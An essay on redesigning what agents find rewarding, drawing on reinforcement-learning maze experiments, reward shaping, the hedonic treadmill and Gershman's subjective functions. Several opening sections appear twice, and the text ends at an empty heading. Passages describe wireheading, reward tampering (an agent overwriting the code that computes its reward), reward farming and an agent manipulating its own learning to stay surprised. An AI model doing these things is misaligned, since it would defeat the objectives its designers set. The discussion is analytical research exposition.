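# Making Pursuit as Rewarding as Attainment: Reward Redesign, Wireheading and the Drive to Finish

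## What does it mean to redesign what an agent finds rewarding?

Reward redesign means deliberately changing what an agent finds rewarding, whether the agent is a person, an animal or a computer program. One version would make pursuing a goal nearly as rewarding as reaching it. Since most of the time spent on any goal goes into the pursuit, this change seems like an easy way to achieve lasting satisfaction, but it also seems likely to remove the reason for finishing anything. Psychologists have approached the problem through the hedonic treadmill, computer scientists through the design of reward functions, and neuroscientists and AI safety researchers through wireheading. "Reward" means slightly different things in these fields and has an exact definition only in computer science.

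### A walker in a maze

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A standard toy problem puts a walker in a small maze with food in the far corner. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) uses a seven-by-seven grid with walls, where the best route to the food takes about twelve steps. At each step the walker moves one square or stays put, and receives a *reward*, written $r$, which is 1 at the food and 0 in an empty square. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the route takes exactly twelve steps and that the walk ends at the food.

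Later rewards count for less. The *discount factor*, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward. The walker learns to maximise the discounted sum

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *value* of a square is the sum the walker can expect from there on, $V(s) = E[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the square next to the food has a value of 1, a square six steps away has $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and the starting square has $0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$. Eleven of the twelve steps give no reward, but value rises all the way along the right path, so the walker can find the food by always moving to the neighbouring square with the highest value.

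It has to learn those values first, and it learns them from the *reward prediction error*, which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the current estimate predicted:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the square the walker leaves and $s'$ is the one it enters. After each step the program moves its estimate of $V(s)$ by some fraction of $\delta$. (The walker in the maze experiments keeps an estimate for each action in each square, but the logic is the same.) The first time the walker reaches the food, from a square it had valued at 0, the error is 1. After enough trips it values that square at 1. The food still gives the same reward, but the walker now expects it, so the error on arrival is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$.

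### Why pay an agent for something other than the goal?

Somebody has to choose the agent's rewards. The *designer's objective* is whatever the designer wants achieved, in this case getting to the food. For animals, evolution is analogous to the designer, and producing offspring is analogous to getting to the food. The obvious scheme is to reward the agent only for achieving the designer's objective.

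Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that the obvious scheme, rewarding an agent directly for what its designer wants, is often a poor one. They consider an agent that learns in a fixed way and might be placed in any of a range of environments. A fitness function scores its whole life. The *optimal reward function* is the one that produces the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

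In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the best one penalised hunger more heavily when the agent was also thirsty (−0.05 against −0.01), and every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included some penalty for thirst. Performance peaked when this extra penalty was 0.04 and fell when it was smaller or larger. Some reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agent did not eat often enough. This illustrates the worry about rewarding pursuit, which is that too much reward for a means can leave the agent with less of the end.

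Why should a separate reward help at all? The best answer I know of in this literature is that real agents are limited.

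## What does it mean to redesign what an agent finds rewarding?

Reward redesign means deliberately changing what an agent finds rewarding, whether the agent is a person, an animal or a computer program. One version would make pursuing a goal nearly as rewarding as reaching it. Most of the time spent on any goal goes into the pursuit, so this change seems like an easy way to achieve lasting satisfaction, but it could also remove the reason to finish anything. Psychologists have approached the problem through the hedonic treadmill, computer scientists through the design of reward functions, and neuroscientists and AI safety researchers through wireheading. "Reward" means something slightly different in each of these fields, and reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, defines it most exactly.

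### A walker in a maze

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A standard toy problem puts a walker in a small maze with food in the far corner. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) uses a seven-by-seven grid with walls, where the best route to the food takes about twelve steps. At each step the walker moves one square or stays put, and receives a number called the *reward*, written $r$, which is 1 at the food and 0 in an empty square. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the route takes exactly twelve steps and that the walk ends at the food.

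Later rewards count for less. The *discount factor*, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward. The walker learns to maximise the discounted sum

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *value* of a square is the discounted sum of rewards the walker can expect from there onwards, $V(s) = E[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the square next to the food has a value of 1, a square six steps away has $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and the starting square has $0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$. Only the last of the twelve steps gives a reward, but value rises at each step along the right path, so the walker can find the food by always moving to the neighbouring square with the highest value.

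It has to learn those values first, and it learns them from the *reward prediction error*, which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the current estimate predicted:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the square the walker leaves and $s'$ the one it enters. After each step the program moves its estimate of $V(s)$ by some fraction of $\delta$. (The walker in the maze experiments keeps an estimate for each action in each square, but the logic is the same.) The first time the walker happens to reach the food, from a square it had valued at 0, the error is 1. After enough trips it values that square at 1, and the error on arrival is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. The food still gives the same reward, but the walker's estimate now predicts it.

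### Why pay an agent for something other than the goal?

A designer has to choose the agent's rewards. The *designer's objective* is what they want the agent to achieve, in this case getting to the food. For animals, evolution is analogous to the designer, and offspring to the food. The obvious scheme is to reward the agent only for achieving the designer's objective.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, start with an agent that has a fixed way of learning, a range of environments it might face, and a fitness function that scores its whole life. They define the *optimal reward function* as the one that produces the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it. This function doesn't have to resemble fitness, and they show that rewarding the agent for fitness itself can work poorly.

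In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions tried, the best one penalised hunger more heavily when the agent was also thirsty (−0.05 against −0.01), and every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included some extra penalty of this kind. Performance peaked when the extra penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around that did better than no extra penalty. Some functions rewarded not being thirsty so heavily that the agent failed to eat often enough, which illustrates the worry that rewarding a means too much can make an agent worse at achieving the end.

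A reward separate from the designer's goal helps because real agents are limited. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, built a forager that lived among three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. In one version the forager could not see the worm until it stood on the same square, and it had no memory of where it had already looked. Rewarded only for eating worms, it ate roughly one every 100,000 steps, while a forager moving at random ate one every 170 or so. When Sorg and colleagues rewarded it mostly for doing things it had not done recently, and only a little for eating worms, it ate one every 13 steps. A forager that could keep track of where it had looked ate one about every 9 steps.

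In another version, the forager could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The special reward helped at intermediate depths and stopped helping at eight steps, which was enough to plan a route to the worm from anywhere. The resulting conjecture is that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from having goals different from its designer's. This is an argument for rewarding *imperfect* agents for steps along the way. The designer's objective remains the only test of whether those rewards were a good idea, and neither experiment was meant to make the agent content.

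### The treadmill and the wire

The *hedonic treadmill* is the tendency of happiness to drift back towards a baseline after good or bad changes. The idea goes back to a 1971 chapter by Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell, who took it from research on perception. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) explain in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* that Harry Helson had proposed that people judge a stimulus against a neutral point set by everything they have met before. For example, a medium-weight object seems heavy to someone used to lifting light ones, but seems light after they have spent a week lifting heavy ones.

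Brickman and Campbell applied this to pleasure. An event pleases a person if it is better than their neutral point, but it also raises that point, so the next event of the same kind pleases them less. Only a constant supply of new and better things could keep a person satisfied, and Brickman and Campbell called pleasure as a goal "an ever-receding illusion". Diener, Lucas and Scollon revised this strong form of the theory in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006), concluding that most people's baseline is above neutral, that baselines differ between people, and that they sometimes move.

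*Wireheading* means raising the reward signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to track. The word comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, a man apparently starves to death while a wire delivers current to the pleasure centre of his brain, and Niven's stories cite real experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains. AISafety.info describes wireheading as something reaching into the agent's head and turning up a counter that records how satisfied it is. On the hedonic treadmill, by contrast, the person's circumstances improve but the counter sinks back.

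### Four changes that are easy to confuse

"Make the pursuit more rewarding" could describe any of four changes to the walker's rewards.

The designer could reward pursuit directly. The walker gets, say, 0.8 for each step it spends working towards the food, and still gets 1 for arriving. The 0.8 is a *pursuit reward*, the 1 is an *attainment reward*, and the attainment reward minus the pursuit reward for one step is the *reward gap*. Here the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.2. The total reward now grows with the length of the walk, which raises the fear that the walker will never finish. The designer also needs a way to tell what counts as working towards the goal, which is easy in a maze but not when the task is writing a novel.

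A *baseline shift* can feel the same during the walk. The designer adds 0.8 to the reward for every step, whatever the agent does, including standing still and eating. The reward for arriving is now 1.8, so the gap between arriving and walking is still 1. If the agent continues forever, a shift of $c$ raises the value of every square by $c/(1-\gamma)$, here 8, so the differences between squares stay the same. If the walk ends at the food, the added reward ends there too, and those differences change.

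A designer can also move reward earlier along the path without changing the total. Suppose each square has a score equal to the fraction of the route completed: 1/12 after one step, 2/12 after two, and so on, except that the square with the food scores 0. At each step, the walker receives its ordinary reward plus the change in score. Ignoring discounting, it gains 1/12 for each step forward and loses 1/12 for each step back. The last step also gives $1 - 11/12 = 1/12$, so the total is still 1.

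Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form, *potential-based shaping*. The extra reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is any score attached to states. They proved that this addition leaves the best policy (the best rule for choosing actions) as it was, and that any other addition may change it unless the designer knows more about the environment. The reward gap in the example above is zero, by the way. Each step of the walk pays exactly as much as the arrival, yet the walker still has every reason to arrive, because pacing back and forth earns nothing. So the size of the gap cannot by itself settle whether an agent will finish.

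Finally, the designer could give the agent control of its own signal. If the maze has a switch that overwrites the code computing the reward, the walker can receive 1 at every step without going near the food. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a gap between the *intended* reward, which encourages the task, and the *observed* reward, which the agent receives. They distinguish such tampering from gaming a reward function, a distinction that matters particularly for pursuit rewards. A walker that steps in and out of a highly rewarded square forever is *reward farming*, because it repeats a rewarded step in the world instead of finishing. The signal works as designed, but the designer chose the wrong thing to reward.

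For a twelve-step walk without discounting, the payments come out like this:

| Rewards | Each step before the last | Step onto the food | Reward gap | A step spent standing still | Total for the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pursuit reward of 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Baseline shift of 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 10.6 |
| Reward moved earlier | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
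| Agent sets its own reward to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

### Satisfaction and persistence

For each of these changes, we can ask how satisfied the agent is and how reliably it finishes what it starts. The second, persistence, is easier to measure. An observer can record what share of the walks end at the food, or how long the walker keeps trying after a new wall blocks its route. Much the same can be done with people and unfinished tasks. Total food collected is the more usual kind of score in reinforcement learning, but it is a rougher measure of persistence because it also depends on how fast the agent learns and how well it explores.

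Psychologists mostly measure people's satisfaction by asking them. Luhmann and Intelisano divide what is measured into three parts: a judgement of life satisfaction, the frequency of pleasant feelings and the frequency of unpleasant ones. These need not change together. Diener and colleagues analysed survey data in which pleasant feelings declined over part of the life span while satisfaction with work and home rose. A redesign might easily raise one measure and lower another, and whether it "worked" would then depend on the question asked.

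A program can't report how satisfied it is, so researchers have to pick some quantity as a stand-in for satisfaction. The walker has at least three candidates. Its reward is 0 for eleven steps and 1 on the twelfth, its value climbs steadily from 0.31 to 1, and its prediction error, once it has learned the maze, is 0 the whole way. Depending on which quantity researchers choose, the walker counts as satisfied only on arrival, more and more as it gets closer, or never.

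Dubey and colleagues chose the reward, and they call their definition of happiness very simple, but their results show that happier agents don't necessarily collect more food. They gave some agents an *aspiration level*, a number that the program subtracts from every reward. With an aspiration level of −0.1, an empty square gives a reward of $0 - (-0.1) = 0.1$. The agent is therefore slightly happy wherever it stands, and will most likely never discover the food. Agents with very high aspirations also did badly, accumulating large negative rewards. The agents that collected the most food tended to be moderately unhappy.

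### A reward number is not a feeling

The last result is described with words like "happy" and "unhappy", but a reward number in a program is not necessarily a feeling. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that rewards in reinforcement learning are abstract signals, and that the theory does not depend on where they come from or what they mean. Psychologists, by contrast, often use "reward" to mean a physical thing, such as food.

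The baseline shift is a reason to be cautious about treating rewards as feelings. Suppose one walker receives 0 for an empty square and 1 for food, while another receives −1 and 0. If their lives never end, the same policy is best for both, and they behave identically once they have learned it. If these rewards were feelings, the first walker would range from indifference to pleasure and the second from misery to indifference, but we couldn't tell from their behaviour which was which. Some programs may have feelings, but the sign of the reward is not evidence that they do.

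Much of the argument about redesign holds even if the agent feels nothing. Whether a walker finishes, keeps returning to a high-reward square or goes for the switch depends on its rewards and its learning rule. Only the claims about welfare depend on treating reward as a feeling: that a pursuit reward makes an artificial agent's life better, that a baseline shift makes it happier, or that a wireheaded program is enjoying itself. People present the opposite difficulty, because they can report how they feel but nobody can read the number, if there is one, that their brains learn from.

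## Why does satisfaction fade after a goal is reached?

Satisfaction fades after some life changes and lasts for years after others. Most of the evidence comes from events such as marriage, redundancy and lottery wins, not all of which are goals. It supports a weaker version of the hedonic treadmill theory than the original. Several theorists argue that fading is useful, because an agent that stayed satisfied would be slower to find anything better.

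### How far the treadmill holds

The treadmill became famous through a small 1978 study in which Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a control group. They interviewed the winners and accident victims within about a year and a half of the event. The winners were no happier than the controls and took less pleasure in everyday events. Psychologists have often cited the accident victims as evidence of adaptation too, because their ratings were above the midpoint of the scale. But when Diener and colleagues recalculated the results, the victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, which most psychologists would call a large difference. The study also couldn't show that anyone had returned to a baseline, because nobody had measured either group's happiness before the event.

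Panel studies survey the same people year after year, so they can show how satisfaction changes after an event. Richard Lucas and others used a large German panel to track life satisfaction before and after several events, and Diener and colleagues summarise the results. Of these events, marriage is the closest to a goal people pursue. On average, it raised satisfaction for a short time before satisfaction returned to its earlier level. After losing a spouse, people took about eight years to return almost to their earlier level. People who divorced or lost their jobs also reported long-lasting drops, and the unemployed seemed to stay less satisfied even after they found work again. For disability, Lucas used two national panels that followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after its onset. People with a certified disability of 100% reported satisfaction 1.2 standard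 deviations below their earlier level, and disabled people in general showed very little recovery.

Changes in satisfaction after marriage vary widely around the average. The people who reacted most positively to their wedding tended to be above their baseline many years later, while others were below it. These differences roughly cancelled out, so the average could be flat even if few individuals adapted completely. People who were less satisfied before marrying gained more in the long run, perhaps because they had less company and support beforehand. Over 17 years of the German panel, satisfaction changed significantly between the first five years and the last five for 24% of respondents.

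The satisfaction people gain from money can last, although money once looked like a clear case of adaptation. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a major draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched controls, and the difference lasted for over a decade with no sign of shrinking. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from Stockholm University's Swedish Institute for Social Research (SOFI), explains that the survey asked separately how happy people were and how satisfied they were with their lives "all in all". Lindqvist and colleagues also found that satisfaction with personal finances was an important part of the lasting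 gain. These results make sense if people consider their bank balance when they judge their lives but don't think about it much day to day.

The hedonic treadmill fails as a general law. It describes the average marriage fairly well, along with everyday good and bad events, which in one study stopped predicting happiness after about two months. It describes disability and unemployment badly. For wealth, the result depends on whether researchers ask about satisfaction or happiness.

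Rewards also lose their effect in animal experiments. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) uses evidence from how hard animals will work for a reward. They will work to turn on a light, but their effort declines markedly within a single session, and fullness can't explain this because they don't consume the light. Effort for food and water declines more slowly. Some of that decline also seems to come from habituation rather than fullness, because the animals respond more again when the experimenter switches to a different food. These experiments measure how strongly a reward motivates animals, not how much pleasure they get from it, so they support only part of the hedonic treadmill theory.

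### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Why would evolution produce animals that get used to good things? Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as an instrument for comparing options, and ask how to calibrate it. (The final version of their paper came out in 2007.) Their example is a forager choosing how to look for fruit. The amount she collects is

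$$y = E[y \mid x] + z$$

where $x$ is her plan and $z$ is luck. She gets an amount of happiness $H(y)$ that depends on her haul, and she chooses the plan with the highest expected happiness. Evolution, which plays the part of the designer, sets the function $H$ so that she collects as much fruit as possible.

Two limits make this difficult. Happiness has a maximum and a minimum, here 1 and 0, because a finite brain can produce only so much of it. The forager also can't tell which of two plans is better if their expected happiness differs by less than a small amount $\varepsilon$, so she picks at random among the plans that seem as good as the best.

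Suppose a forager can bring home anywhere from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit and must choose between two routes. One yields 105 pieces on average and the other 100, each with a standard deviation of 10. If her happiness rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the whole range, the better route gives her only 0.005 more happiness on average. If she can't detect differences below 0.01, she will choose between the routes at random. Now suppose her happiness is 0 for any haul below 102.5 and 1 for any haul above it. The better route beats this benchmark about 60% of the time and the worse one about 40%, so the difference in average happiness is 0.2, which she will notice easily.

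Rayo and Becker prove that a single step like this is the best possible happiness function. To make the best plan stand out from a slightly worse one, happiness should be 1 for every haul that is more likely under the best plan and 0 for every haul that is more likely under the worse one. The two probability curves cross only once, so the only step is at that crossing. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the step moves towards the haul the forager should expect if she chooses well.

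The benchmark then has to move with her circumstances. If a good season adds 400 pieces to both routes, both beat 102.5 practically every time and she can no longer tell them apart, so the benchmark needs to rise to 502.5. When conditions persist from one day to the next, past hauls help predict the next one. In the simplest version of the model, the best benchmark is yesterday's haul, so the forager is happy if she did better than yesterday. Since she is already choosing the best plan, this depends entirely on luck, and if good and bad luck are equally likely, she is happy half the time however much fruit she has.

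The same logic explains comparisons with other people. If everyone's haul depends on the weather, a neighbour's haul helps to show whether the forager's own poor haul came from a bad plan or bad weather, so it should be part of the benchmark. A larger current haul for the neighbour raises the benchmark, but larger past hauls lower it. A neighbour who has recently become richer therefore makes the forager less happy than one who was always richer.

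In Rayo and Becker's model, fading satisfaction need not weaken a forager's drive to do well, because she can get today's happiness only from today's haul. They consider whether she would hold back today to lower tomorrow's benchmark. When the benchmark is yesterday's haul, collecting slightly less lowers her expected happiness today and raises it by the same amount tomorrow. Holding back therefore isn't worthwhile if she discounts the future at all, though it might be with other kinds of habit.

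The argument depends on happiness having a maximum and minimum and on perception being imperfect. Without a maximum and minimum, evolution could make happiness rise so steeply that the forager noticed every difference. If her perception were perfect, any function that rose with the haul would work. The sharp step also results from the model's simplifications. A smoother S-shaped curve is best if extreme happiness is physically costly or if the forager knows things about her surroundings that her happiness function can't depend on. Happiness would still re-centre in either case. The model's bigger assumption is that evolution found the best function.

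### The three-part reward

Dubey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without limiting what the agent can perceive. Their question was whether habituation and comparison help an agent learn. They gave agents in mazes a reward with three parts:

$$f = w_1 r + w_2 (r - Q) + w_3 (r - \rho)$$

The first part is the objective reward, $r$, which is 1 for food. The second is $r$ minus what the agent expected, $Q$, which is its current estimate of the value of the action it has just taken. The third compares $r$ with a fixed aspiration level, $\rho$. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ each range from 0 to 1, and the researchers tried 1,330 combinations of them with many aspiration levels.

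The second part makes the reward fade. Suppose an agent has only this part, with a weight of 1, and can stay at the food for as long as it likes. On its first visit it expects nothing, so its reward is $1 - 0 = 1$. As it stays, $Q$ rises. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Dubey and colleagues used, $Q$ settles at about 0.99, so the reward falls to about 0.01 even though the agent is eating as much as before.

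The mazes also contained poison squares worth −1 and sinkholes that were hard to leave, and one move in ten went astray. The researchers ran the agents in 100 versions of each maze and added up the objective reward each agent collected in its lifetime, ignoring the other two parts. These are the average scores for the best agent of each kind:

| World | Objective only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
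|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, agent can stay at the food | 1322 | 1447 | 2097 | 2067 |
| Small maze, agent moved to a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small maze, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1483 | 2669 | 2846 |
| Large maze, agent moved to a random square after eating | low | low | 103 | 130 |

The lifetimes differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Comparison makes by far the largest difference, but comparison with a fixed aspiration level doesn't make satisfaction fade. An agent that aspires to 0.9 and receives 1 gets 0.1 on every visit. Expectation does make satisfaction fade, but it hardly helped on its own in the two stable small mazes. (The gap between 1322 and 1447 is small next to standard deviations of around 600.) It clearly helped when the food moved, and it improved on comparison in the large maze. The results therefore support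 the claim that habituation helps when the world changes or rewards are rare, which is narrower than the claim that dissatisfaction is useful.

Dubey and colleagues illustrate why comparison works with a corridor of four squares, where the agent starts in the first and food is in the last. All estimates start at 0. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 receives −0.95 in the first square, so its estimate for that square drops below 0. The unvisited second square still has a higher estimate of 0, so the agent moves there. It receives −0.95 again, moves on and soon reaches the food. An agent with only the objective reward receives 0 in the first square and learns nothing from it, so it wanders back and forth until it reaches the food by chance.

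When the food moves, an agent with a high estimate of the old location's value is slower to leave it. An agent with only the objective reward eventually estimates the value of staying at the food as $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, while an agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 estimates it as only $0.05/0.01 = 5$. The first time the food is missing, both have a prediction error of −1, but one estimate has to fall from 100 and the other from 5. Adding the expectation part to the second agent's reward with equal weight gives an estimate of about 1.04 and an error of about −2, so this agent abandons the empty square fastest.

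### The contented agent

The agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 misses the food because it receives a reward of 0.1 in every empty square. Its estimate for the first square it tries rises above 0, while its estimates for untried squares stay at 0. It therefore favors squares it has already tried, and its occasional random moves are unlikely to take it all the way through the gaps in the walls.

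This agent would be much better off at the food, even by its own measure. Staying in an empty square forever is worth $0.1/0.01 = 10$ to it, and staying at the food would be worth $1.1/0.01 = 110$. Lowering the aspiration level only shifts the baseline, so the best policy is still to go to the food, but the shift stops the agent from *learning* that policy. A designer who wants the search itself to be pleasant could easily make this mistake by rewarding the agent for every step, whether or not it makes progress.

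Does exploration require unhappiness, then? I don't think the maze results show this. What the comparison agent needs is for familiar squares to look worse than unfamiliar ones, and a designer can also arrange this by making the agent optimistic about the unfamiliar ones. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison can't be reduced to optimistic starting estimates. But for an agent with a fixed aspiration level and no expectation part, in a world that never ends, the two are algebraically the same if the starting estimates are high enough. Write $Q$ for the estimate the agent is updating and $Q'$ for its best estimate at the next step. Then

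$$(r - \rho) + \gamma Q' - Q = r + \gamma (Q' + k) - (Q + k), \qquad k = \frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the prediction error of an agent that subtracts $\rho$ from every reward. The right side is the error of an agent that receives the ordinary reward but whose estimates all start $k$ higher. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $k$ is 90. Both agents make the same moves, so they find the food equally fast.

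Which agent is happier depends on whether reward or prediction error is the proxy for happiness. The optimist receives 0.9 more reward at every step, but the two agents' prediction errors are identical, so the optimist is just as disappointed by that measure. Similarly, the contented agent would explore as well as an ordinary one if its estimates started at 10 instead of 0. It gets stuck because it is content and also expects nothing better elsewhere.

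Simpler experiments also suggest that dissatisfaction is only one of several ways to get an agent to explore. Dubey and colleagues gave agents a choice of ten slot machines, one of which paid more on average. An agent with only the objective reward scored 4384, one with a fixed aspiration level scored 4649, and one with a rising aspiration level scored 4796. A standard algorithm called UCB, which gives a bonus to machines it has seldom tried, scored 4876 without any aspiration level. The agents with aspiration levels did better than UCB when the researchers shuffled the machines halfway through, but standard UCB isn't designed for payoffs that change.

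High aspirations can also make an agent so dissatisfied that it fails to finish. In the large maze, a simplified version of the experiment sent the agent back to its starting square after each meal. The comparison agent had been there so often that its estimate for that square had become very negative, and it began to avoid the food because eating led back there. From the square next to the food, it took three steps to reach the food instead of one. The expectation part prevented this because once the agent expects something bad, an ordinary empty square is a pleasant surprise, which stops the estimate from falling further. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life also helped, raising the score from 132 to 145.

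With ten nearly identical slot machines, aspirations brought no benefit (4786 against 4792) and only made the rewards feel worse, if they felt like anything. When the machines' payouts drifted constantly, the best strategy was to raise the aspiration level by 0.005 at every step, from 1.5 to about 26.5 over 5,000 steps. The agent that did this collected more than any other, but its own reward kept falling.

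### A goal that stops attracting

The maze agents all have a goal that someone else chose. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, considers an agent that chooses its own goals. It receives a reward of 1 at whichever goal it picks and 0 everywhere else. If it picked goals by their value, it would choose the nearest easy one over and over. Gershman wants an agent that moves on once it has succeeded, and proposes picking goals by *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the prediction errors the agent can expect on the way to the goal.

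This sum has a simple form. Each prediction error adds the discounted estimate for the next state and subtracts the estimate for the current one, so nearly all the estimates cancel. What remains is

$$U = V - \hat{V}$$

where $V$ is the value the agent would really get by pursuing the goal from where it stands, and $\hat{V}$ is its current estimate of that value. In the twelve-step maze with a discount factor of 0.9, the starting square has a true value of about 0.31. A walker that knows a way to the food but still estimates the value at 0 has an expected prediction error of 0.31. Once its estimate has risen to 0.31, the expected error is 0. The food is worth as much as ever, but going there again no longer attracts the walker. A hopeless goal doesn't attract it either, because $V$ is then close to 0 to begin with. The agent ends up choosing goals that it can reach and hasn't yet learned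 to expect.

Gershman also allows for a mixture, $\alpha V + (1-\alpha)U$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. When the agent has learned everything about a goal, $U$ is 0 and the goal keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of its value. The mixture seems more realistic for animals, which keep working for food long after it stops surprising them.

An agent that chooses its own rewards could cheat by deciding that everything is rewarding. If it gives itself a reward of 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, each state is worth 10. The agent has positive prediction errors while it expects less than that, but its estimate soon reaches 10 and the expected error falls to 0. Because the positive errors don't last, this agent gains little from deceiving itself, whereas an agent that maximised value would keep the 10. The agent could also cheat by learning slowly so that it stays surprised, but Gershman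 answers that slower learning reduces value because the agent then gets less of what it is pursuing.

The first half of this argument is sound, but I'm less convinced by the second. Suppose an agent could hold all its estimates down by the same amount, say 1. It would still choose just as well, because the differences between its options would stay the same, but with a discount factor of 0.9, each step would add 0.1 to its prediction error. Ordinary learning would correct the estimates, so this works only if the agent can interfere with its own learning. Gershman's theory makes this kind of cheating harder but doesn't rule it out. He suggests that people may differ in $\alpha$, and so in how prone they are to self-deception.

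Another difficulty with the theory is that an agent that can foresee a positive surprise would normally raise its estimate at once, which would remove the surprise. Gershman therefore assumes that the estimate stays fixed, or changes slowly, while the agent works out its expected errors. He hasn't yet turned the proposal into a practical algorithm, so nobody knows how well such an agent would do in a large world.

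The human evidence for it is suggestive. In a gambling experiment by Robb Rutledge and colleagues, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were at that moment. Whether this kind of happiness can be positive on average is a further problem. Gershman also cites experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz with four- and five-year-olds. Children told to fetch a box of stickers from the end of a spiral marked on the floor all walked straight to it, while most of those told to play walked along the spiral. Children at play evidently want more than the quickest reward. They might be looking for positive surprises, as Gershman proposes, or they might simply enjoy following a spiral.

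### Did satisfaction evolve to fade for these reasons?

These models show that fading *can* be useful. To infer that it evolved because it was useful in these ways, we would need more.

One difficulty is that there are too many possible explanations. Rayo and Becker argue that fading keeps satisfaction accurate as a coarse measure, while Dubey and colleagues argue that it helps an agent learn when its world changes or rewards are scarce. Others have suggested that fading protects people from extreme emotional states, or that it frees attention for whatever is new. All of these could be true at once, and a simulation in which one of them works doesn't count against the others. Fading might also be a by-product of how nervous systems respond to any constant stimulus, such as a smell.

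The models also predict more adaptation than people show. Rayo and Becker's forager has the same expected happiness every day, whatever happened to her before. By the same logic, a disabled person's expectations would fall to match their circumstances, and they would then be as happy as before. The panel studies found nothing like this. A benchmark that adjusts slowly might explain part of the gap, but seven years is a long time to keep expecting the old life. Theories based on attention fit these findings better. Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler proposed that a circumstance stops affecting people when they stop paying attention to it, which would explain why someone might get used to a new house but not to constant pain. Diener and colleagues noted in 2006 that nobody had rigorously tested this idea, and that such theories didn't obviously explain why unemployment leaves people less satisfied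 even after they find another job.

The findings on Swedish lottery winners are less of a problem for the models than they first seem. The models describe a signal that guides the next choice, and life satisfaction, a considered judgement of one's whole life, is probably not that signal. Reported happiness is closer to it, and the prize had a smaller effect on happiness than on life satisfaction.

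Evidence from people provides a stronger objection to the idea that contentment is rarely adaptive. Around three quarters of the samples that Ed Diener and Carol Diener reviewed in 1996 reported more pleasant than unpleasant feelings, and positive moods seem to make people more inclined to explore and take up new goals. The maze agent explores less when it is content, because a single number both measures how well it is doing and determines whether it stays put. In people, these seem to be at least partly separate. Too much of a good mood may still be a disadvantage. In one study that Dubey and colleagues cite, slightly less happy people had higher incomes and more education than the happiest, although this is only a correlation and income doesn't measure reproductive success.

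I would therefore limit the evolutionary claim to creatures that are content whatever their circumstances and have no other reason to explore. A direct test would compare related species, or populations of one species, some living in stable environments and others in changing ones. If Dubey and colleagues are right about the purpose of habituation, animals whose food supply keeps moving should get used to rewards faster than relatives whose food stays in one place.

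## How much can pursuit be rewarded before finishing stops paying?

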